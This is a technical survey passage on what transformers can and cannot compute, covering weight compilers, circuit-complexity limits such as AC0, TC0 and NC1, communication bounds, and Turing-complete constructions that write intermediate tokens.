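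The result is within ⅓ of the correct sign at every length, so the confidence no longer vanishes, but the numbers grow with length. The best score can exceed the next by as little as order $1/n^2$, and multiplying the scores by a factor of order $n^2 \log n$ is enough to compensate for so small a gap.

### Compilers from programs to weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, carries out such constructions automatically. It accepts a subset of RASP and turns selectors into queries and keys, and element-wise operations into ReLU layers. Yang and Chiang point out that Tracr needs a maximum input length and that its ReLU layers only approximate the operations.

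ALTA, a compiler by Shaw and colleagues from 2024, describes a feed-forward layer as a list of rules. Each rule becomes one hidden unit that is active when certain variables have certain values, like a row of a truth table that ignores the irrelevant bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified ALTA to produce fewer weights, which was necessary for its proofs about how short a transformer's description can be. For example, two rules are enough to raise or lower a running total by 1, whatever its current value, because the residual connection adds the change to the old total.

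Researchers also use compiled models to test interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network computes from its weights and hidden states. Because a compiled model's program is known, researchers can check a method's answer against it, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a trained model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recommends networks with known mechanisms as controlled tests for this reason. A method that passes may still fail on trained weights, which may be less sparse and less neatly separated.

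The same paper found that leading language models can act as informal compilers. Given a game's description and source code, they devised a rule-based strategy and wrote out the weights of a small network that carried it out. One network had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486 and used 6 of its 32 first-layer units. Ordinary programs written by the same models scored higher than the networks.

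Another use is to add exact algorithms to existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) explains why Tracr's output does not fit them. Tracr assumes bias terms in the feed-forward layers, absolute positions and no normalization, whereas many current models have no biases, encode positions by rotating queries and keys, and normalize throughout. The paper instead compiles circuits into pretrained weights without training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists compilers that have put a processor and a file system into models of the Qwen3.5 family. The paper itself compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a host model, which receives the network's output as ordinary tokens.

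A method called Learning Transformer Programs works in the opposite direction by training a transformer under constraints that let software convert its learned weights into a readable Python program. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) groups it with RASP and Tracr as "neural compilation".

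## What no construction can do in a single pass

With enough hidden units, a transformer can compute any function of a bounded prefix by looking it up in a truth table, but the table grows exponentially with the prefix length. If the number of layers is fixed and the network's size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$, there are functions that no choice of weights can compute.

A proof that no transformer of a given type can compute a function in a single pass has to cover infinitely many possible weights. Researchers usually show that a restricted kind of circuit can simulate every transformer of that type, then apply a known theorem that no such circuit computes the function.

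### Three classes of circuit

A Boolean circuit passes input bits through a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem on strings of all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each $n$. In the following classes, size may grow only polynomially with $n$:

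- AC0 allows constant depth and uses NOT gates together with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which return 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 limits AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log n$.

NC1 contains TC0, which contains AC0. PARITY and MAJORITY are in TC0 but outside AC0. Ajtai and, separately, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that PARITY is outside AC0.

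The proof sets most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, so the outputs of both become constant. Gates with few inputs depend on only a few bits. Repeating this layer by layer makes the circuit's output constant while some input bits are still free. The circuit therefore can't compute PARITY, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer. Strobl and colleagues describe how Hahn adapted this method to transformers in 2020 and showed directly that transformers with unique-hard attention cannot recognize PARITY or balanced brackets.

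### Simulating a transformer layer by layer

With unique-hard attention, each head copies from a single position. If each layer has $H$ heads, a hidden state depends on at most $H + 1$ tokens after the first layer and at most $(H+1)^L$ after $L$ layers, which is four tokens for two layers with one head each. A circuit can represent the hidden state by listing these tokens and their positions, which takes roughly a constant times $\log n$ bits. The argument works at any precision because the circuit does not need to store the state's numerical values.

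The circuit simulates a head in three steps:

1. It compares the scores of every two positions. Three hidden states determine the result (the query's and the two keys'), so this is a function of $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$. Its truth table has $n^c$ rows, which is polynomial.
2. A position wins if it beats every other position, with ties broken to one side. One AND gate per position checks this.
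3. An OR gate over all positions copies each bit of the winner's description.

Each layer adds constant depth to the circuit, so the whole simulation stays in AC0, as Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022. The circuit's size is polynomial in the input length, but the polynomial's degree grows with $(H+1)^L$, so the circuit for a deep model would be enormous. The theorem can show that no single model computes a function at every input length, but it does not give the length at which a particular model must fail.

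Softmax and average-hard attention can mix information from all positions, so listing a few tokens is no longer enough. If the width is constant and each number has about $\log n$ bits, a hidden state also has about $\log n$ bits, so truth tables of polynomial size can compute scores, exponentials and the feed-forward step. The exception is the attention sum, which adds $n$ terms. AC0 circuits cannot add $n$ single bits, because the last bit of the total is their parity, which AC0 circuits cannot compute.

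Majority gates make this addition possible. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least $k$ of its other inputs are 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the tests for $k = 1, 2, 3$ succeed and the test for $k = 4$ fails, so the count is 3. To add longer numbers, the circuit counts the ones in each binary column and combines the column totals. A truth table can then do the division, which involves only two numbers of about $\log n$ bits. Only the sum over positions needs majority gates, which puts these transformers in TC0.

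At constant precision, if the model rounds after every addition, the attention sum has only a fixed number of possible values, so a finite automaton can track it. This alone does not put the sum in AC0, because finite automata can also compute PARITY. But rounded addition preserves order: if one total is larger than another, adding the same number to both never makes it the smaller one. Repeating the same additions therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. For example, a three-bit counter that stops at 7 counts up to 7 and stays there, so it gives the same total for eight ones as for nine. The total cannot alternate between two values, and automata without such cycles lie within AC0, so the sum does too.

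Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the AC0 limit for constant precision holds even when the width grows polynomially with $n$. However, the limit depends on rounding inside the attention sum. The transformers that match C-RASP do not round that sum, and they can compute MAJORITY even though all their other numbers have constant precision.

Both limits are essentially tight if the width may grow polynomially. Li and colleagues proved that constant-precision transformers can then compute everything in AC0, and that logarithmic-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0. Transformers with unique-hard attention do not reach their limit. Barceló and colleagues found languages in AC0 that none of them can recognize.

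### An exact match with the star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that transformers with rightmost unique-hard attention, a strict causal mask and no positional encoding recognize exactly the star-free languages. A strict mask lets a position attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. Strobl and colleagues note that these transformers are less expressive with the ordinary causal mask.

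A language is star-free if one can build it from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without the "repeat any number of times" operator (the star) of regular expressions. Equivalently, a first-order formula about the order of positions defines it. For example,

$$\forall x\, \forall y\, \big(a(x) \wedge b(y) \rightarrow x < y\big)$$

defines the strings in which every a comes before every b. Formulas of this kind can describe the order of events, but they cannot count modulo a number.

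The construction translates such formulas into temporal logic, whose main operator is "since". The statement "$\alpha$ since $\beta$" is true at a position if $\beta$ was true at some earlier position and $\alpha$ has been true everywhere in between. One attention head can evaluate this statement by giving score 1 to every position where $\beta$ is true or $\alpha$ is false, and 0 to all others. It selects the rightmost position with the highest score and returns whether $\beta$ is true there. If $\beta$ is true there, $\alpha$ has been true at every position since. If $\beta$ is false there, $\alpha$ is false there too and $\beta$ has not been true since, so the statement is false.

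Let $\alpha$ be "the letter is e" and $\beta$ "the letter is b". At the last letter of "beeb", the head skips both e's, finds the first b and returns true. At the last letter of "beab", it finds the a and returns false. The head can detect two b's with only e's between them, which no C-RASP program can do. C-RASP can compute MAJORITY, which is not star-free, so neither class contains the other.

The converse holds because, without positional encodings, only finitely many hidden states are possible. A first-order formula can then define which position a head selects by listing the states in order of their scores.

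Adding a positional encoding extends the match between the transformer and logic. Periodic encodings such as $(-1)^j$ let the transformer test a position modulo a number, so it can check whether a string has even length. Arbitrary encodings let it test any property of a single position. It still cannot recognize PARITY, because it remains within AC0, which does not contain PARITY.

### From two objects to five

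PARITY is a small tracking problem. If you swap two objects for every 1 in the input and leave them alone for every 0, they end in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even.

Counting is still enough to track three objects. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, possibly followed by a reversal. A reversal changes the direction of all later rotations, so we can count the reversals before each step, give each rotation the right sign, and take the signed total modulo 3. Tracking four objects can also be reduced to a series of counting steps, but tracking five cannot.

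Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. Number the places 1 to 5, and let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ move the objects as follows:

- $\sigma$: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
- $\tau$: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

Applying $\sigma$, then $\tau$, then undoing $\sigma$, then undoing $\tau$ produces the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, which moves every object. Suppose we carry out the two $\sigma$ steps only if a bit $x$ is 1, and the two $\tau$ steps only if a bit $y$ is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel and all objects return to their places. The final arrangement therefore encodes $x$ AND $y$.

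Replacing each bit with a sequence that encodes another gate turns a circuit into one list of rearrangements. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ gives at most $n^{2c}$ rearrangements, which is polynomial in $n$. If TC0 circuits could compute whether such a list returns five objects to their original places, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

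| Task | Unique-hard attention | Constant precision throughout | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | impossible | impossible | possible |
| MAJORITY | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Tracking five objects | impossible | impossible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The entries without a condition are proved. Tracking five objects is outside AC0 because it includes PARITY as a special case, in which each 1 in the input swaps the same two objects. At logarithmic precision, a single head with uniform attention computes MAJORITY, and the constructions that look up the number of ones compute PARITY.

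The limit on tracking applies to a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers can grow with the input, a transformer can store the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements at each position after layer $\ell$. In the next layer, a head retrieves the stored effect from $2^\ell$ positions earlier, and the feed-forward step combines it with the current one. With 120 possible rearrangements, a truth table for this step needs 14,400 units. Twenty layers are enough for a million rearrangements. Intermediate tokens also remove the limit, since the model can output the current arrangement after each step.

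### Is TC0 different from NC1?

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no one appears to have proved it as of early December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta described even the question of whether TC0 equals P, the apparently far larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as open.

AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the main results of OpenAI's October release, including the unique games conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. None of these results separates TC0 from NC1. The November proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not separate them either, because it concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers.

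Another result from November concerns the number of ordinary logic gates needed to check whether a list contains a duplicate. According to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026), the computer scientist Or Zamir noticed that an intermediate step in OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication gives a new lower bound, so this number must grow slightly faster than the length of the input. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that no polynomial number of gates is enough at any constant depth.

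Widespread belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence for it than it used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument that a transformer cannot track five objects in a single pass would fail.

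Other limits on transformers with logarithmic precision depend on similar assumptions. Strobl and colleagues give the examples of evaluating Boolean formulas, which is outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1, and solving systems of linear equations, which is outside TC0 if some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be solved with logarithmic memory.

At least one limit needs no unproven assumption. Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix. To compute the permanent, one multiplies the entries for every way of choosing one from each row and column, then adds the products. A circuit family is uniform if a simple procedure generates the circuit for each input length. Without this condition, a family could have the answers to undecidable problems built in, and so could a positional encoding. The result therefore applies to transformers whose weights and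 encodings are easy to compute.

### What attention can carry between positions

Communication arguments limit the information that passes between positions, but not the difficulty of the computation at each position. Suppose the input is two strings of $m$ bits followed by a fixed question token, and the model must decide whether the strings are equal. If one party holds the first string and another holds the second, the question is how many bits the first party must send.

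For a transformer with one layer, the first party only needs to send the second a short message. Each head at the question token computes a sum of weighted values and a sum of weights. The first party can calculate its share of both sums and send it to the second party, which adds its own share, divides the first sum by the second, and applies the feed-forward step. If the $H$ heads have $D$ value coordinates in total and each number takes $p$ bits, the message has $(D + H)p$ bits.

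If this is less than $m$, two different first strings must produce the same message. The second party then gives the same answer for both, although at most one of them equals the second string. Hence

$$(D + H)\,p \ge m.$$

This proof is unconditional. With one head and one value coordinate, it limits strings to $2p$ bits, close to the exact limit of $2p - 1$ that Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman found for a single softmax layer. With 64 heads, 8,192 value coordinates and 16-bit numbers, the limit rises to about 132,000 bits, so the proof rules out little for large language models.

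In 2023, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used a communication argument to prove that a single attention layer must grow almost in proportion to the input to find three input numbers that add up to zero modulo a given number. A small layer is enough to find pairs that do. Attention scores compare two positions at a time, which suits pairs but not triples.

The simple argument fails with more layers. After the first layer, each position in the second string may hold a different mixture of information from the first string. The first party would then have to send a separate message for each position, and together these messages could be longer than its whole string.

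Chen, Peng and Wu overcame this problem for transformers with a causal mask in 2024. In their task, the prompt lists several functions as tables, and the model must apply them one after another, using each result as the next input. They proved that, for every constant $L$, composing $L$ functions with an $L$-layer transformer requires a width that grows as some power of $n$. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller model is enough. Unlike the limit on tracking five objects, this result does not depend on TC0 ≠ NC1.

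The causal mask is important in their proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar bound without the mask would imply new lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

Communication models can also show what transformers could do if each position had unlimited computing power. In massively parallel computation, many machines each hold a small part of the input, compute freely on it and exchange limited messages in rounds. Altabaa and colleagues describe results by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that translate such protocols into transformers and back, with the number of layers proportional to the number of rounds. Tracking five objects through a million rearrangements is easy in this model. A thousand machines can each combine a thousand rearrangements, and one machine can then combine the results. The TC0 argument rules out this method because it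 also limits the work done at each position.

### A bandwidth model without a proved link

Schnabel and colleagues proposed bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO) in 2025 as a model of how much information must flow from a prefix to the rest of the input. For any split of the input, the suffix receives an $a$-bit summary of the prefix and at most $b$ of its tokens, selected by an attention function that can see the suffix. A task is BAPO-easy if constant $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length.

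Looking up a token by its position is easy, because the suffix specifies which token to retrieve. Recognizing any regular language is also easy, because the summary of the prefix can hold the state of a finite automaton. For example, seven bits are enough to track the order of five objects, which have 120 possible arrangements. MAJORITY is hard, because it requires the count of ones in the prefix, and the number of possible counts grows with length.

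This reverses the ranking under TC0, where MAJORITY is easy and tracking five objects is probably impossible. The two models limit different resources, since BAPO allows unlimited computation on each side of the split. BAPO's definition of "hard" is also strict. A 1,000-bit prefix has 1,001 possible counts of ones, so ten bits can send any of them, yet MAJORITY still counts as hard.

No theorem connects BAPO to transformers in either direction. MAJORITY is BAPO-hard, yet a uniform attention head can compute it, so BAPO-hardness does not prove that a transformer cannot do a task. Schnabel and colleagues propose the model as a hypothesis about the effective bandwidth of language models, so it has to be tested by experiment.

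### Output sequences that no prompt produces

The constructions so far choose weights to suit the task. *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines what a model can produce when only the prompt may change. It calls an output sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it. The paper proves that the maximum length of accessible sequences grows linearly with the length of the prompt. Beyond a critical length, the proportion of accessible sequences falls exponentially. Each additional prompt token can make only a limited number of output tokens accessible.

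A counting argument shows why limits of this form are plausible. If a model always chooses its most likely next token, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens, there are $A^k$ prompts of length $k$ and $A^m$ sequences of length $m$, so the prompts can produce at most a fraction $A^{k-m}$ of the sequences. For $A = 100{,}000$, they can produce at most one sequence in $10^{50}$ when the output is ten tokens longer than the prompt.

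The limits in the paper hold even with unbounded context and computation time, so generating for longer does not remove them. They do not rule out copying a long text, because a prompt that contains the text grows with the output.

An arbitrary input vector can carry far more information than a token. The paper's experiments used such vectors, found by search as in the work of Kuratov and colleagues, on several sizes of Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. The results confirmed the linear growth and the exponential decline, and the measured capacity came close to the paper's upper limit. This limit is presumably much lower than the one from counting bits, since the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues found used only a small part of their bits.

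## Constructions that write intermediate tokens

The proof that a transformer cannot track five objects (if TC0 ≠ NC1) assumes that the transformer answers after one pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read everything written so far. Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers, but a written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can use it. A model with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can therefore run a computation through about 40,000 layers in a row.

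Many problems require the model to carry only a few bits from one step to the next, which a single token can hold. To compute PARITY, the model can write the running parity after each bit. For 1101 it writes "odd, even, even, odd". Each token depends only on the one before it and on one bit of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this works for every finite automaton. After reading $n$ input tokens, their transformer writes the automaton's $n$ successive states and then the answer. For the $k$-th state, a head fetches the $k$-th input token and a feed-forward layer looks up the next state in a table. To track the order of five objects, the model needs 120 different tokens, one for each possible order.

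### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states, like an automaton, and a tape of unlimited length. At each step, its head reads the symbol in one cell of the tape. A fixed table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol to write in the cell, whether to move the head left or right, and which state to enter. Given enough time, Turing machines can run any algorithm. An architecture is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine.

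The tape can grow far beyond what one hidden state can hold, so the transformer never stores it in one place. For each step of the machine, it writes a token that records only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the move (+1 for right, −1 for left). The next pass then works out the rest:

1. It adds up all the moves to find the head's current cell.
2. It finds the latest earlier step at which the head was on that cell.
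3. It reads the symbol written at that step. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original content, which is an input token or a blank.
4. It takes the current state from the last token and looks up the next token in a truth table.

Consider a textbook machine that checks whether a string consists of some a's followed by equally many b's. It replaces an a with X, moves right to the first b, replaces that with Y, and goes back for the next a. On the input "ab", its first three steps use these rules:

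- In state *start*, reading a: write X, move right, enter *seek*.
- In state *seek*, reading b: write Y, move left, enter *back*.
- In state *back*, reading X: write X, move right, enter *start*.

Cell $i$ initially holds the $i$-th input token, and the head starts on cell 1.

| Step | Sum of earlier moves | Cell | Latest visit | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | a | *seek*, X, +1 |
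| 2 | 1 | 2 | none | b | *back*, Y, −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | step 1 | X | *start*, X, +1 |

At step 4 the moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 2 again. The machine last visited that cell at step 2, when it wrote Y. Reading Y in state *start* means no a's are left, so the machine then checks that no b's are left either.

### Finding the latest visit

An attention head that adds up the moves over $i$ positions returns the sum divided by $i$. Cell numbers from different steps therefore have different denominators, but the transformer still has to compare them.

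*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) uses a positional encoding that supplies the numbers $1$, $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ at position $i$. Its attention selects the position where the dot product of query and key is closest to zero. To fetch the input at position $j$, the construction uses $1$ and $i$ to form the query $(1, j)$ and the keys $(i, -1)$. Their dot product is $i - j$, which is zero at position $j$.

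The other two numbers help find the latest visit. Suppose the machine has made $i$ steps and now needs the content of cell $c$. Let $c_j$ be the cell it visited at step $j$. The query and key are

$$q = \left(\frac{c}{i},\ \frac{1}{i},\ \frac{1}{3i^2}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\frac{1}{j},\ -\frac{c_j}{j},\ \frac{1}{j^2}\right),$$

and their dot product is

$$q \cdot k_j = \frac{1}{ij}\left(c - c_j + \frac{1}{3ij}\right).$$

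If $c_j = c$, only the small last term is left. It is at most $1/(3i^2)$ and is smallest for the latest visit, while a step on any other cell gives an absolute value of at least $2/(3i^2)$. For step 4 of the example, $i = 3$ and $c = 2$. Steps 1, 2 and 3 give 0.370, 0.009 and 0.115, so attention correctly selects step 2.

If the head has never been on cell $c$, the value closest to zero belongs to the most recent step. The head moves at every step, so that step cannot have been a visit to $c$, and the network therefore treats the cell as blank.

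The simulation uses one layer to encode the input and three to generate the output. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, the width is $2|Q| + 4|\Sigma| + 11$, or 41 for five states and five symbols. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and average-hard attention.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out a problem with the coordinate $i$: layer normalization keeps a transformer from representing numbers that grow without bound. Their own construction removes the denominators with the normalized vector already described for lookups by position, which they call the layer-norm hash:

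$$\phi(x, y) = \text{layernorm}(x,\ y,\ -x,\ -y).$$

Normalization gives this vector length 1 and cancels any common positive factor, so $\phi(c/i,\ 1/i) = \phi(c, 1)$ for every $i$. Two cell numbers $c$ and $k$ can now be compared directly, whatever steps they come from:

$$\phi(c,1) \cdot \phi(k,1) = \frac{ck + 1}{\sqrt{(c^2+1)(k^2+1)}}.$$

This is 1 if $c = k$ and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 1 and 2 it is 0.949. For cells 100 and 101 it is 0.999999995, which hard attention can still distinguish from 1.

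The construction needs no positional encoding, because averaging over a special start token gives $1/i$. To select the latest visit, it subtracts from each score a term based on a quantity that changes steadily with position. The head also returns the hash of the cell it found. The cell it was looking for is blank if its hash differs from the returned one. The proof requires a strict causal mask, which hides the current position from attention. It also lets each layer normalize selected coordinates instead of the whole vector.

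### What each budget of tokens can do

One token simulates one step, so $t(n)$ tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper bounds on what transformers with logarithmic precision can compute with $t(n)$ tokens. An ordinary computer can simulate such a transformer by storing only the written tokens and recomputing each pass from scratch, which takes memory of order $t(n) + \log n$. If it stores the keys and values instead, it makes $n + t(n)$ passes, each over at most $n + t(n)$ positions, so the simulation takes time of about $(n + t(n))^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

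| Tokens written | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| order $\log n$ | what a single pass can do | TC0 |
| order $n$ | all regular languages and all problems a Turing machine solves in linear time | context-sensitive languages; roughly quadratic time |
| polynomial in $n$ | all problems in P | P |
| unlimited | everything a Turing machine can recognize | the same |

Merrill and Sabharwal placed transformers with logarithmically many tokens in L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter limit of TC0, or AC0 at constant precision. So few tokens add little power because a circuit can test every possible chain in parallel. With a fixed number of possible tokens, the number of chains of length $c \log n$ is polynomial in $n$. For each chain, the circuit checks all the tokens at the same time, testing whether the transformer would have written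 each one after the ones before it. Only the chain that the transformer would actually write passes every check, and the circuit returns that chain's answer.

With a linear number of tokens, the transformer can track five objects, but it can recognize only context-sensitive languages, a class that contains every language a machine can recognize with memory proportional to the input. It may not recognize all context-free languages, the ones that ordinary grammars with nested phrases generate. If it could, some algorithm would recognize them in roughly quadratic time, faster than the best known algorithms, which take about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices.

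A quadratic number of intermediate tokens is enough to decide whether a path leads from one node of a directed network to another. With polynomially many, the transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Polynomially many tokens can still take a lot of computation, however. For an input of 10,000 tokens, generating $n^2$ intermediate tokens takes 100 million passes through the model.

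With an unlimited budget, the model writes tokens until it produces a special stop token, and on some inputs it never does.

### One transformer that takes its program from the prompt

The constructions so far need different weights for every Turing machine. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a single transformer that reads the program from its prompt. Every computable function has a prompt, the same for all inputs, that makes this transformer compute it. The weights and vocabulary are the same for every function.

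The prompts are programs for a machine with two tapes of bits, A and B. An instruction can move a head by one cell, write 0 or 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular bit. For example, this program flips the current bit on tape A:

- 0: if the bit on A is 1, go to 3
- 1: write 0's opposite, 1, on A
- 2: halt
- 3: write 0 on A
- 4: halt

As the transformer executes the program, it writes tokens that record the steps and uses these tokens to reconstruct the tapes. Simulating $t$ steps of an arbitrary Turing machine takes on the order of $t \log t$ tokens. The extra factor of $\log t$ comes from simulating any number of tapes with two. The construction uses average-hard attention, and its precision grows as $\log(n + t)$.

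The transformer's finite weights cannot store all the functions, because there are infinitely many. The finite prompt cannot list the answers, because it has to work for inputs of every length. The programs that convert the input into tokens and extract the answer run in linear time, which is not enough to compute the functions in general.

A short program can generate a very long output, but by the earlier counting argument, no short prompt can produce most long sequences. Universality also means that no algorithm can always predict from the prompt and the input whether this transformer will ever stop, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. These results concern weights that Qiu and colleagues chose by hand, and they do not show that a trained language model will execute any program it is given.

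### Replacing the tape with counters

Looking up a tape cell with softmax attention is difficult because the scores of neighbouring cells can be almost equal. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating counter machines. A counter machine has a fixed number of integer counters instead of a tape, and it can add fixed amounts to them and test whether they are zero. These machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

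The transformer writes one token for each transition of the counter machine. Suppose transition $p$ adds 2 to a counter that starts at zero and transition $q$ subtracts 1. After five $p$'s and three $q$'s, the counter holds 5 × 2 − 3 = 7. A C-RASP program can test whether the counter is zero by comparing counts of tokens, and the last token identifies the current state. Intermediate tokens also let C-RASP compute PARITY, which it cannot do in a single pass. For a string with at least one 1, the program can write one token for each 1, alternating between "odd" and "even", so that the last token is the answer.

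Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by $\log n$ and allow hidden units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Under these assumptions, they prove Turing completeness for inputs over a one-letter alphabet, and for languages in which only the number of each letter matters. The result does not extend to languages such as palindromes, because these programs have no way to retrieve letters by position. They therefore add relative positional encodings, which adjust an attention score according to the positions of the two tokens. The program can then convert the input string into a number for the counter machine, which gives full Turing completeness. They also prove that an idealized learning procedure would find such solutions.

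Counters can make a simulation extremely slow. A 30-bit tape becomes a number of up to about a billion. Since the machine can only add fixed amounts, doubling a number of that size takes on the order of a billion steps, and the transformer writes a token for each step.

### Using the context window as a queue

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation keeps every token in its context, and its numbers need more bits as the text grows. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses parameters of constant size and a context window of only about $s$ tokens, where $s$ is the number of tape cells the machine uses. The window works like a queue, so the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. The model reads a symbol before it drops out and writes the updated version at the other end.

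An earlier construction by Li and Wang kept the whole tape in one queue. To reach a cell, the model might have to copy the entire tape, so one machine step could take $s$ tokens. The December 2025 version divides each tape among queues of increasing size. The smallest queues hold the symbols near the head and cycle quickly. The larger ones hold distant symbols, and the model rarely needs to move blocks between them.

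For a machine with $k$ tapes and a transformer whose number of heads times number of layers is $K$, this reduces the number of tokens per step to order $s^{6k/K}$. With two tapes, $s$ equal to a million cells, and 12 layers of four heads each, the exponent is ¼, so each step takes about 32 tokens instead of a million, ignoring constant factors in both cases. Every head attends a fixed distance back, so the time to compute a token does not grow with the length of the text.

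Pérez and colleagues noted that their model loses Turing completeness at fixed precision, because its positional encoding can then take only finitely many values. Li and Wang avoid this problem with a relative encoding that changes with the length of the input. Only the learned parameters have constant size, and setting the encoding requires knowing $s$ in advance. Whether training can find such weights is an open question.

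Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, show that a transformer with a sliding window needs no positional encodings. Their transformer only needs to compute whether each symbol occurs an even or odd number of times in the window. Suppose the window holds "abbac" and the model writes b. The oldest symbol drops out, which leaves "bbacb". The counts of a's and b's have both gone from even to odd. Adding the b changed the count of b's, so the symbol that left must have been an a. If no parity had changed, the symbol that left would have been another b.

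The model can identify the front of the queue without knowing the position of any token, and a machine with one queue is Turing-complete. Each written token also specifies whether the oldest token should leave, so the window can grow when the computation needs more space. The vocabulary and the number of parameters are constant, but computing the parities takes logarithmic precision. The model uses only the order in which tokens leave the window, and Li and colleagues stress that it does not recover their order inside it.

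### What Turing completeness means with a finite window

No real model has unlimited memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window. Suppose a model always chooses the most likely next token, and this choice depends only on the last $W$ tokens. With a vocabulary of size $A$, the window can have at most $A^W$ different contents, so the model is a finite automaton, although an enormous one. If it writes for long enough, the contents of the window must recur, and from then on the output repeats forever.

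The same is true of every physical computer. Turing completeness means that the construction can use a longer window without new learned weights, provided that precision and any positional encoding grow as the proof requires. The window size determines which computations fit. With 256,000 tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation can run an $n^2$-step algorithm on inputs of up to about 500 tokens. Li and Wang's simulation can run for any number of steps, but only on a tape that fits in the window.

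### Distributions instead of decisions

Nowak and colleagues object that comparing language models with Turing machines is a category error. A Turing machine decides whether a string belongs to a language, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings. The simulations also write symbols outside the machine's alphabet, so their outputs cannot equal the machine's.

To fix the comparison, Nowak and colleagues use probabilistic Turing machines, which choose each step at random with given probabilities and so define a distribution over output strings. They delete the transformer's intermediate tokens with a simple finite-state procedure and consider the distribution of the remaining strings. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. They prove that transformers with intermediate tokens and logarithmic precision can represent the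 distribution of every probabilistic Turing machine.

Summing the probabilities of all the hidden chains that produce the same string can by itself make a model more expressive. Suppose a model first writes a hidden token, H or T, with equal probability. After H, every letter is an a with probability 0.9 and otherwise a b. After T, these probabilities are reversed. If we delete the hidden token, the string begins with "aa" with probability ½(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41. The probability that the next letter is an a is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one a and 0.89 after two, and it keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it. A deterministic automaton that reads only the visible letters would need a different state for each of these values, and therefore infinitely many states, whereas two are enough with the hidden token.

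A probabilistic Turing machine may run forever, so the probabilities of all its finite outputs can add up to less than 1. Nowak and colleagues' definition of a language model allows for this.

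## Assumptions that decide what a construction proves

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about transformers with softmax attention and standard layer normalization. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang et al., 2026) proves that such a transformer can decide some problems that no algorithm can solve. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) proves that such a transformer can compute only constant functions on long enough inputs.

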